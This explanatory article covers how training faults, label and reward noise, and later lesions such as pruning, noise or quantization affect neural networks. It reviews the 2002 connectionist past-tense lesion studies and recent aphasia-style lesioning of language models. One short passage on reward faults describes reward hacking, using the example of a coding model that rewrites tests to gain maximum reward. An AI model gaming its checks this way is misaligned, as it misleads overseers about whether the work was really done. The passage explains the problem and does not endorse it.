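# How interrupted, noisy or degraded training changes what AI systems can do and how they fail

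## How a system is trained and where damage can enter

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Training a large network can take months and occupy many thousands of chips. During that time, machines can crash and chips can miscalculate without triggering an alarm. Some of the examples may contain mistakes, and some of the scores used to guide training may reward the wrong behaviour. Damage can also occur after training, when somebody removes or disturbs parts of the finished network. Engineers, machine-learning researchers and psychologists have each studied some of these faults. For every fault, we can ask whether it only slows learning, leaves a lasting gap in what the network can do, or teaches the network something that nobody wanted it to learn.

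### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A network consists of layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Connections join the units of one layer to those of the next, and each has a numerical strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, transforms the sum and passes the result on. These signals are the network's activations, and they change with every input. The weights hold what the network has learned. They start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

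Training needs a measure of how bad the nonsense is. That measure is the loss, a single number that grows with the distance between the network's output and the output it should have given. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves each weight a small way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇L

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

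A network with one weight illustrates this. Suppose it multiplies its input by w, the input is 2 and the target is 6, so the right weight is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss, the squared difference between output and target, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so raising w would lower the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Each further step removes two fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so the weight rises to 2.28 and then 2.57.

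In practice, training programs average the gradient over a batch of examples. Most then compute each step from running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which are called the optimizer state. With a common setting, each new gradient makes up a tenth of the running average and the older ones fade by a tenth per step, so a single bad gradient also affects later steps. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy from which they can resume the run. The training run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, began from a small language model's public checkpoint at step 1,907,359, which held both the weights and the optimizer state.

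### Three kinds of training

Language models begin with pretraining. The network receives a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next: about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of these log-probabilities over a whole text, which training tries to maximize. Nobody has to label the text because it supplies its own targets, but this means every error in it becomes a target too. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow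 instructions.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. The update rule and the kind of loss stay the same, but usually only the response tokens count toward the loss, so the network learns to imitate the responses. Developers often split these stages further. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, went through pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to long texts, fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

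In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers instead of imitating given ones. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from human preferences or from a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers use it for mathematics and code. One common method has the network attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so training makes the right attempt more probable and the other three less probable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. When the verifier checks only the answer, training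 reinforces or discourages the whole chain based on that answer, so it also reinforces any bad steps in a chain that reaches a right answer.

### Where damage can enter

Software researchers have usually sorted faults by the part of the program that needs fixing. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), for instance, builds on a list with categories such as the model, the inputs, GPU use and the training process. This helps with debugging, but sorting faults by what reaches the weights is more useful for understanding how they affect learning. That gives five cases: the run stops, the computation is wrong, the data are wrong, the reward is wrong, or someone damages the system after training.

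The most visible failure is a run that stops. When a machine fails and the job ends, engineers reload the last checkpoint. They lose the steps since that checkpoint, but the steps before it were correct. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) separates explicit failures, where an error message and a faulty machine reveal the source, from implicit ones, such as a job that hangs or a training curve that drifts for no obvious reason.

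A single hardware fault can stop a training run or make it compute wrong results. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a fault that reaches the software either has no effect, crashes or freezes the program, or causes silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no alarm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large runs to hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long stress on the chip. The run then continues from a corrupted state, and how much that matters depends on which value is wrong and by how much. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a flipped bit that turns 3.141 into 3248; a flip in another position would lose only a little precision. They also point out that the network uses a wrong activation once and discards it, though it can still distort that step's gradient, whereas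 an error in a weight's gradient goes into the weight and stays there. *TrainSDC* (2026) therefore centres any risk assessment on whether the effect of a corrupted value disappears or persists in later updates. In bad cases the damage becomes visible as a loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss that may subside, or as divergence, a rise from which the run does not recover.

Wrong data can produce the same false gradient as a faulty chip. Rerunning the step on a healthy machine removes the chip's error, but a wrong label gives the same false gradient on every machine. A label is the answer attached to a training example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines label noise as any difference between that answer and the true one, and *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) lists human error, faulty annotation tools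 and corrupted files among the causes.

Wrong labels and wrong rewards do damage in different ways. A label specifies the correct action whatever the learner did, while a reward only evaluates the action the learner took, as Marmara University's lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* explain. Barto, writing in the 1990s, concluded that a reinforcement learner therefore has to try alternatives and compare their scores, sometimes long after acting. If the label for France's capital is "Lyon", training pushes the network towards that answer at once, even if the network would never have given it. A verifier that accepts "Lyon" has no effect until the network gives that answer, and then strengthens it each time it beats the group average. The harm a bad reward can do therefore depends on what the network already tends to try. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because RLVR still uses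 a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a mistake in that set becomes a mistake by the verifier.

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it marks right, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it marks wrong. Even when every mark is accurate, a reward can be faulty because it measures the wrong thing. For example, a coding model rewarded for the number of tests it passes can get the maximum reward by rewriting the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

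Damage can also enter after training, for example when somebody deletes connections from a finished system or adds noise to its activations. A chip fault during training can alter the same weights by the same amount, but it differs because further updates follow. Somebody who damages a base model before fine-tuning it is therefore damaging a system that is still learning. *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, 2002) compared the same damage before and after training in small networks. It used the term "startstate" for damage that is present from the beginning, so that the system learns with it, and "endstate" for damage that occurs once training is over.

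### Random noise and systematic error

Bad data, bad rewards and bad chips can all cause random or systematic errors, and the kind of error often matters more than the number of errors. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement, and notes that people generally assume its average to be zero. Systematic error is the part that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". A kitchen scale whose display flickers a few grams either way has random error, so the average of twenty weighings is close to the true weight. Averaging does not correct the systematic error of a scale that reads 50 grams heavy because nobody set it to zero.

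The one-weight network behaves in the same way. If the correct target is 6 but a random half of the examples give 5 and the other half give 7, the errors cancel on average and the weight hovers around the correct value, 3. If every example gives 8 instead, the weight settles at 4, the loss falls to zero, and the training record shows no sign of the error.

Labels in real data sets lie between these extremes. The mildest kind of label noise is symmetric, meaning that each label has the same chance of flipping to any other class. With ten classes and four labels in ten wrong, 60% of cat photographs are still labelled "cat" and no single wrong class gets more than about 4%, so the correct label is still by far the most common. In class-dependent noise, certain classes tend to be mistaken for particular others, as when annotators keep labelling huskies as wolves. Noise can also depend on the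 individual example. If only the huskies photographed in snow are labelled as wolves, a network can learn the rule "snow means wolf" from the errors. Hardware faults divide in the same way. A stray particle that flips one bit once is close to random noise, while errors from a permanent defect, as Tyagi and colleagues stress, can recur across training steps.

### Delay, deficit and unwanted learning

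The mildest outcome is a delay, in which learning is slower but still reaches the normal result. A pupil who misses two weeks with flu and catches up by the summer exams has been delayed. The one-weight network is also delayed if a chip reverses the sign of its first gradient. The weight then drops from 1 to 0.2 instead of rising to 1.8, but two correct steps later it reaches 1.99, so the mistake has delayed training by about two steps.

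A deficit is a loss of capability that further normal training does not remove. A pianist with a permanently stiff finger will never be able to play some passages, even after years of practice. Similarly, if something prevented the single weight from rising above 2, the output would stop at 4, however long the training and however good the data. In practice, a deficit is hard to tell from a long delay, because someone has to decide when to stop waiting for recovery. A deficit may also outlast the fault that caused it. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith mention a hypothesis that trouble with hearing at a crucial stage leaves children with a lasting language impairment even after their hearing recovers. A critical period is a stretch of training in which a temporary fault does lasting harm.

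Unwanted learning differs from the other outcomes because the system may still have learned everything it was meant to. A learner driver whose uncle taught him to rest his foot on the clutch may drive well but still have that habit. The network whose target was always 8 is also an example of unwanted learning, since it learned the wrong thing quickly and completely. More training on the same data will not help it, though training on correct data may. One fault can also have two of these outcomes at once. For example, bad labels may both slow the learning of the true pattern and teach a false one.

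The effect of damage depends heavily on whether the system is still learning. In a version of the small network with two weights on the same input, the output is the input times their sum. If the weights start out equal, training brings both to 1.5, and an input of 2 gives the correct output of 6. Deleting one weight after training removes part of what the network has learned, so the output drops to 3 and stays there without further updates. If the weight is deleted before training, the network loses only spare capacity, because training brings the other weight to 3 and the output is still 6.

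In a large network this adaptation spreads well beyond the site of the damage. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, agree with Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith that learning after early damage shapes the undamaged parts as well as the damaged ones. The undamaged parts may take over the missing function, perhaps badly and perhaps to the detriment of their own. But a network in training adapts to a false target as readily as to a missing connection, and it has no way to distinguish the two. Damage to a finished network can remove or distort what it does, but the network learns nothing from it. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith say that a network still in training can compensate only if enough resources remain and the material to be learned stays reliable.

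## The same damage before and after training

Psychologists used small neural networks as models of the mind decades before large language models existed, and they often damaged these networks deliberately. One of their questions was whether a child who never learns to read properly has the same underlying fault as an adult who loses the ability after a stroke. Modellers imitate the child's case by damaging a network before training it, and the adult's by damaging it afterwards. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith applied the same kinds of damage to one network at both times, which they say nobody had done before.

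### Earlier models of reading disorders

People with surface dyslexia read regular words well but misread words with irregular spellings, pronouncing "quay" as "kway". People with phonological dyslexia have trouble reading invented words such as "nog". Psychologists have found both patterns in children and in adults with brain injuries.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith review reading models that learn to turn spelling into sound through a layer of hidden units between the input and the output. Patterson and colleagues removed hidden units or connections from a trained model and found that this impaired its reading of irregular words most. Seidenberg and McClelland removed hidden units before training and found the same pattern. To model phonological dyslexia, Harm and Seidenberg added noise to the part of the model that handles sounds, throughout training in one study and after training in another.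 They described the two impairments as identical in form. These results suggest that the timing of damage hardly matters.

Models of the English past tense suggest that the effect of damage depends on whether it occurs before or after training. When Joanisse and Seidenberg damaged the part of a trained network that represents verb meanings, the network became markedly worse at producing irregular past tenses. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used a different model and weakened the contribution of meaning before training. Their network learned irregular verbs more slowly but eventually reached the normal level.

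All these comparisons are between different networks, so a difference in design could hide or mimic an effect of timing. A low score on irregular words is also ambiguous, because irregular words lag behind regular ones in normal learning, and some modellers reproduced surface dyslexia by giving an undamaged network less training.

### One network damaged at two times

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith built a network that learned to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. It trained on 500 artificial one-syllable verbs that copied the main features of English. Of these, 410 were regular (like "tame", "tamed"). The other 90 were exceptions: 68 changed their vowel (like "hide", "hid"), 20 stayed the same (like "hit") and two were entirely irregular (like "go", "went"). The network had 90 input units, 50 hidden units and 100 output units, with 9,500 connections between them. It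 went through the whole list 5,000 times. The researchers trained six copies from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

After normal training, the network scored 100% on both regular verbs and exceptions. It also gave the correct regular ending to 77% of 410 new verbs that each shared two sounds with a verb on the list. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan suggest that this last score was modest because the list had too many exceptions for its size and represented the endings crudely.

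Removing connections did far more harm after training than before. Removing 2.5% of a trained network's connections, about 240, lowered its score on regular verbs to roughly 90%. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith had to remove 80%, or about 7,600, before training to get the same score. As in the earlier network with two weights, damage after training destroys what the connections have stored, while damage before training removes only some of the capacity to learn. The 80% figure is rough, because when McClelland and Lupyan trained the network again on the same verbs with 80% of its connections missing, it reached only 75% on regular verbs.

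Noise had the opposite effect. The experimenters added a random number, zero on average, to each hidden unit's activation, which could range from 0 to 1. The network learned nothing when noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 was present throughout training. A normally trained network still gave some correct answers when the standard deviation reached 0.7.

A trained network tolerates noise because each unit squeezes the sum of its incoming signals into the range from 0 to 1, and its output changes little near either limit. For example, a sum of 6 gives an output of 0.998 and a sum of 4 gives 0.982. Training pushes many units towards these limits, where even a large disturbance barely changes their output. An untrained network lacks this protection. Noise also enters its weights, because training uses the disturbed activations to calculate each correction. As Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith put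 it, the network never receives a reliable version of what it must learn.

The experimenters left the training noise on when they tested the network, so a low score could mean that the network had learned little or that the noise was disrupting what it had learned. Noise during the test cannot be the whole explanation, because a normally trained network still got 87% of regular verbs right with noise of 0.25. But training in noise may produce weights that noise disturbs more easily. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith don't report testing the network with the noise off, which would separate these possibilities, or training it further without noise, which would show whether it could catch up.

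For the third kind of damage, they changed how sharply each unit responds. A unit's output is

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

where x is the sum of its incoming signals and T, called the temperature, is normally 1. With x = 1 the output is 0.73. Lowering T to 0.25 raises it to 0.98, and for x = −1 it lowers the output from 0.27 to 0.02. The unit now behaves almost like an on-off switch. In a trained network, this change cut the score on exceptions from 100% to 30%, while regular verbs suffered only a small dip. Before training, the same change had little effect.

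Early sharpening is harmless because a network that trains with sharp units can learn smaller weights and do exactly what a normal network does. In the formula, if every weight is a quarter of its usual size, x is too, and dividing x by 0.25 restores the original value. A network sharpened after training keeps weights that suit the old units. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith conclude that exceptions depend more than regular verbs on a particular sharpness of response. Making the units less sharp, with T at 4, did little harm before or after training.

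### Equal scores on regular verbs, unequal scores on exceptions

Even where early and late damage seemed to have similar effects, they affected exceptions differently. With noise of 0.075 throughout training, the network scored 90% on regular verbs and 69% on exceptions. With noise of 0.25 after training, it scored 87% on regular verbs and 79% on exceptions. Removing connections had a similar result. Among networks with equal scores on regular verbs, those damaged before training did worse on exceptions and better on new verbs. With mild early damage, the network even scored higher on new verbs than the healthy network did.

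Randomly deleting connections after training hurts both regular verbs and exceptions because they use many of the same connections. When a network has few connections from the start, the regular pattern takes up most of them, because the 410 regular verbs all push the weights in similar directions while each exception needs its own adjustment. McClelland and Lupyan add that an exception depends on a particular combination of sounds, which a sparsely connected network has trouble detecting.

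Anybody who tested only regular verbs would have judged the two networks equally damaged. An average over the whole list would also have shown little difference, since 82% of the verbs were regular.

### Learning after the damage

The experiment changed both the timing of the damage and the amount of learning that followed. A network damaged before training went through the verbs 5,000 times afterwards, while a network damaged after training got no further practice. Levine, Regier and Solomon raised this problem in a commentary published alongside Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's paper. They pointed out that people with brain injuries go on learning, and that clinicians cannot judge the lasting deficit until at least a year after the injury. They also objected that the lesions differed in size, removing 50% to 95% of connections before training and 1% to 30% after it.

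Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answered the second objection well. The levels of noise and the changes to the units were the same at both times, and early lesions of up to 30% had left performance at its ceiling, so there was nothing to compare in that range. On the first objection, they agreed that freezing the trained network was unrealistic. Their results therefore leave open whether losing 2.5% of the connections causes a lasting deficit or only a delay that a little more training would remove.

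The speed of an injury also matters if the network keeps learning. In the two-weight network, suddenly deleting the first weight after training lowers the output from 6 to 3. If learning continues, the second weight makes up two fifths of the remaining gap at each step, so the output climbs to 4.2, then 4.92, and eventually returns to 6. If the first weight instead cannot learn and shrinks by a tenth of its original size at each step, the second weight grows as the first one fades, and the output never drops more than 0.75 below its correct value. Both injuries end with the second weight at 3 and a correct output, but the slow one causes a much smaller drop in output along the way. Without learning, the output ends at 3 whether the injury is sudden or slow. The example is favourable because one weight can fully replace the other.

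Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith mention a result, unpublished at the time, from a second network with two routes from input to output. The timing of the damage did not affect how processing was divided between the routes, as long as the network had the same amount of training time. This suggests that late injury can seem to do more lasting harm than early injury simply because less learning follows it. It does not rule out critical periods in other networks, including ones where the fault is only temporary.

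In people, early brain injury does seem to have different effects from later injury. Levine and her co-authors report that children with early damage to the left side of the brain have milder language problems than people injured later, but that a wider range of their abilities is affected. A common explanation, called "crowding", is that healthy areas take over language and have less capacity left for their usual work. The harm can take years to appear. Children with early injuries to one area of the brain had lower average IQs than other children after the age of seven, but not before.

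The network had only 9,500 weights and practised every example 5,000 times, which also limits how far its numbers apply elsewhere. A large language model has billions of weights and does not practise each example that often. So much repetition gives a damaged network an unusually good chance to work around missing connections. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith found the same pattern of results when they changed the number of hidden units and the way they encoded the verbs. However, networks close to the limit of their capacity were more vulnerable, so the contrast between 2.5% and 80% should vary between networks and tasks. Researchers have since measured the effect directly in language models by removing parts of them after training.

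### Residual Normality

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith wanted to use these networks to test a common argument about children's disorders. It goes as follows:

1. The normal adult mind has separate components for separate jobs, for example one that applies the rule "add -ed" and another that stores irregular past tenses.
2. A developmental disorder can stop one component from developing.
3. The other components still develop normally.
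4. Therefore, a normal score on some skill shows that its component is normal, and a low score reveals which component is missing.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith call the third premise Residual Normality. It is more plausible for an injured adult, whose components formed before the damage. For a child, it means that the other components developed normally, and they complain that researchers have usually assumed this without evidence. In their example, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, scored in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, and some researchers concluded that this ability had developed normally. Closer study found that people with the syndrome relied more than others on single features and less on the arrangement of the whole face.

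One test used a network with two routes from input to output. The direct route suited regular verbs, while the other passed through 20 hidden units and could handle exceptions better. With normal training, the routes partly specialised. The experimenters measured this by removing half the connections in one route and checking which verbs the network then handled worse.

The experimenters then damaged one route before training by removing 60% to 100% of its connections. The intact route took over some of the damaged route's work and became worse at its own, whereas under Residual Normality it would have learned only its usual job. Early damage also left a weakness that ordinary scores did not reveal. Even networks with reasonable scores lost more performance than healthy ones when the experimenters removed further connections at the end.

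The experimenters could not tell from scores alone whether Residual Normality held. They built another version in which it held by design, by training the direct route only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions. After early damage to the indirect route, both versions did badly on exceptions and well or nearly well on regular verbs. The good score on regular verbs came from a normal direct route in the separately trained version, but from two routes that had both developed abnormally in the original.

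Levine and her co-authors showed that simple algebra predicts this failure of Residual Normality. Apart from a constant, the network changes each connection to an output unit by

Δw = η(d − a)s

where η is the learning rate, d is the correct output, a is the actual output and s is the activation of the unit that sends the signal. The actual output depends on both routes. Suppose that the correct output is 1 and a healthy network gives 0.9. The error is 0.1. If damage to the indirect route lowers the output to 0.5, the error becomes 0.5, and the correction to a connection in the undamaged direct route is five times as large. In a network of this kind, complete Residual Normality is therefore impossible. Language models also adjust all their weights to reduce an error at a shared output, so the same reasoning applies to them, although it does not say how large the effect will be.

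The algebra also supports an objection from Cooper, another commentator. Both simulations used the same learning method, which is known for its ability to compensate, and other methods might compensate more or less. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith replied that they chose this kind of network because most models of development used it. They accept that Residual Normality could hold in other systems. In a model by Mareschal and colleagues, for example, one route learns what an object is and the other learns where it is. Neither route receives enough information to learn the other's task, so an intact route would almost have to develop normally.

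### The critics and the reply

Temple and Clahsen (2002) made the most direct objection in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children*. They argue that no developmental disorder has provided evidence of a mind organized in a fundamentally different way, and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality in both children and adults. In one arithmetic disorder, for example, people cannot carry out calculation procedures but may still know 95% of number facts. They also claim that the two-route simulation supports their view, because damage to the indirect route left regular verbs intact.

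Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith replied that it did not. Accuracy on regular verbs fell from 100% to 99% when the indirect route lost 60% of its connections before training, and to 95% when it lost 90%. On a list of 410 regular verbs, that is about 4 and 20 mistakes respectively. A clinician who saw these losses in a child would probably call the ability normal. The change in what each route did is better evidence against Residual Normality, but it is much harder to observe in a child. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith say that they do not rule out Residual Normality for any particular disorder, but they want its supporters to demonstrate it with evidence about development, because a good score can come from an unusual process.

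Ramus offered evidence of that general kind from 16 adults with dyslexia. All had difficulty with the sounds of language, but five performed normally on every test of hearing, vision and movement. He took this as a clear case of Residual Normality. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith welcomed the attempt but answered that these five might have had unusually good sensory or motor skills that compensated for a wider problem. They recommended following infants at risk of dyslexia instead of testing adults, who have had a lifetime to adapt.

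McClelland and Lupyan questioned psychologists' usual evidence for the first premise, that the mind has separate components. That evidence is a double dissociation, in which one group of people does worse on task A than on task B and another group shows the reverse. McClelland and Lupyan produced this pattern with the original single-route network, which has no separate components for regular verbs and exceptions. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, the network scored 22% on exceptions, far below its score on regular verbs. In another run, they kept all the connections but erased the regular ending from the correct answer 60% of the time, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it. That network scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions.

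McClelland and Lupyan conclude that double dissociations are weak evidence for separate components, even in adults. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accepted the demonstration as an extension of their own work. McClelland and Lupyan do not defend the demonstration as a realistic model of language impairment, since a real hearing problem would probably affect some exceptions too.

The two runs also failed for different reasons. The first network could learn less because it was missing connections, while the second had its full capacity but learned from bad data. The target answers for regular verbs lacked the ending more often than not, so training mostly taught the second network to leave the ending off. Its low score on regular verbs came largely from this unwanted learning, although a lost ability could produce the same score.

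## Damage to trained language models and other modern networks

Engineers routinely damage finished language models to make them smaller and cheaper to run. They delete weights or store them less precisely, and accept some loss of quality. Other researchers damage language models to find out what the parts do, as psychologists did with small networks. Most of these damaged models get no further training.

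### Pruning, noise and quantization

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens through several parallel units called heads. The feed-forward part then processes each token's signals separately. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole heads or layers. Researchers can also add random noise to the weights, sometimes to test for hidden abilities. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a smaller set of values. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces the number of possible values from up to 65,536 to 16.

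Light pruning usually does little harm, but the harm grows quickly as more is removed. *PIP* (2025) removed layers from OPT-1.3B, an older model with 1.3 billion weights, and measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 16.9 in the intact model to 20.4 with 12.5% of the model removed, 38.7 with 20.8% removed and 98.9 with 29.2% removed. It rose less in a model five times as large, from 13.2 to 35.3 with 31.2% removed.

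Repetition is a common early symptom. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave models the first 50 tokens of a text and had them write 200 more. Pruned models got stuck repeating the same words or phrases more often than intact ones. Fine-tuning after pruning restored some of the lost knowledge, but repetition remained a problem.

### Unequal losses and unequal weights

Average accuracy can hide a severe loss in a small area. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on certain classes and unusual pictures fell far more than on the rest. In the 2002 simulations, average accuracy similarly hid the loss on irregular verbs. Accuracy also reveals little about how a model fails. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about language models,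 where an incoherent answer and a fluent but irrelevant one may both count as wrong.

Some weights also matter far more than others. Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting a single weight could leave a model with billions of weights unable to write sensible text. Such a weight does not have to be especially large, because its effect also depends on the signal it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 multiplying a signal of 1,000 contributes 500, a thousand times more than a weight of 5 multiplying a signal of 0.1.

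Yu and colleagues located these weights by looking for spikes in the activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that they were critical in two sizes of the open model OLMo. In two other models, zeroing the largest weights had no effect, so size alone does not identify a super weight. Other models may have super weights that a search by size would miss.

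### Scoring damaged models with aphasia tests

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in ungrammatical fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Clinical tests for aphasia distinguish many kinds of error, so several groups have used them to describe how damaged language models fail.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion weights each. In each trial they zeroed between a quarter and all of one block of weights in one layer. The damaged models then did tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked more than 112,000 answers for symptoms on a list adapted from a clinical test.

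Attention damage caused symptoms in 57% of answers and feed-forward damage in 59%. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sound structure of words. These differences were reliable but small, at most about two percentage points for each symptom.

The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Damage to the earliest layers caused most of the missing word endings and overly simple sentences, and damage about 60% of the way through the network caused most of the false starts. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Larger models were more resistant to damage, and damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms in a model with seven billion weights.

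Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, also found that early layers were the most vulnerable. They added noise to LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, in one of its 40 language layers at a time. They multiplied each affected weight by 1 plus a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. Even the lowest setting changes the sign of nearly one affected weight in five, so the damage is severe. Averaged over all settings, the model named 20% of the pictures correctly after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last.

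As noise in the last ten layers increased, the model first gave related words and then invented ones. One damaged version called a tractor "sassd". Noise in the first ten layers soon made the model give invented words or no answer. One likely reason is that every later layer depends on the early layers' output.

The two studies differ on damage to the last layers. Roll and colleagues found that it had almost no effect, while Yang and colleagues found invented words in the output. The kind of damage may explain the difference. Each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the model, so zeroing a layer removes one contribution, while strong noise adds a false one.

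### Targeted and random damage

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which parts of a model are damaged. They fine-tuned copies of two models on the speech of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the models' units by how much each contributed to this learning. Then, in the original models, they replaced the weights of up to 2% of the units with random values, choosing either the top-ranked units or the same number at random.

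Targeted damage consistently lowered scores more than random damage did on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. When asked how it was, one model replied "YES, I am doing well today" after random damage but only "Yes" after Broca-targeted damage. Scores below 93.8 count as aphasia, but this threshold needs careful interpretation because the undamaged models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, so a drop of about one point is enough to cross it.

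The comparison shows that the ranking found important units. It is weaker evidence that these units are specific to one disorder, because a unit that helps a model learn patients' speech may be important for language in general. In the ordinary model, OLMo, Broca- and Wernicke-targeted damage ended up lowering the score by similar amounts. Their effects differed more clearly in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

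*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested more directly whether damage could produce a particular disorder. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, then searched for attention heads whose removal made the answer resemble a chosen type of aphasia, according to a classifier trained on patients' speech. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. Removing 101 heads from one model reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

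However, the heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily. The two sets typically shared about half the heads of the smaller set, and overall they shared three times as many as chance would predict. The search had selected heads for their effect on a single answer. On other prompts, the damaged models showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. Their language was still worse on those prompts, so the damage was general.

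### Differences from patients

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech with the same checklist, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. The damaged models' symptoms were quite different:

| Symptom | Human samples | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
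| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

In a smaller set that speech therapists had checked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of 255 samples from models. Some of the repetition in the models' answers occurs because they always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. The researchers still conclude that aphasia depends heavily on how the human brain learns and processes language, since damage to a different language system produces different patterns.

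Yang and colleagues claim a much closer likeness. They divided naming responses into seven categories and, for 97.8% of 278 patients, found a damaged version of the model that matched the patient in at least six. However, they had 200,000 damaged versions to compare with each patient, from 4,000 settings with 50 random draws each. When they drew only five settings at random, 35% of patients had such a match, compared with 26% of artificial profiles that kept the frequency of each error but ignored which errors occurred together. The model's errors therefore combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but much of the 97.8% comes from the size of the search.

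The model also rarely confused words that sound alike, such as "butterfly" and "buttercup". These errors never exceeded about 8% of responses on average, even in the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% among patients who mainly make this kind of error. Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not organize words by sound, so it cannot easily produce a real word that sounds similar.

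### Retraining the undamaged parts

The 2002 simulations did not show how well a trained network would recover if it could keep learning after the damage. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this in OLMoE in *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025). They first damaged its 1,024 experts one at a time by replacing their weights with random values. Damaging most experts had little effect, but damaging one in the first layer lowered the score on a grammar test from 75.4% to 71.8%. The test is to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

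The researchers then damaged about a tenth of the experts that mattered for grammar, starting with the most important but sparing a few that also mattered greatly for meaning. The grammar score fell to 57.4%. They froze the damaged experts and trained the undamaged ones on everyday conversations, which raised the score to 65.4% and recovered 44% of the loss. Recovery was weaker in a second model with damage to the experts for meaning. The correlation between its judgements of sentence similarity and human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.09 after the damage and rose to 0.21 after retraining, a recovery of 25%.

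It is unclear whether the remaining loss is a deficit or part of a delay. The grammar score was 63.0% after training on a quarter of the conversations and was still rising when the researchers had used them all. The correlation for meaning rose from 0.12 to 0.21 with the last quarter alone, so more conversations might have improved both measures further.

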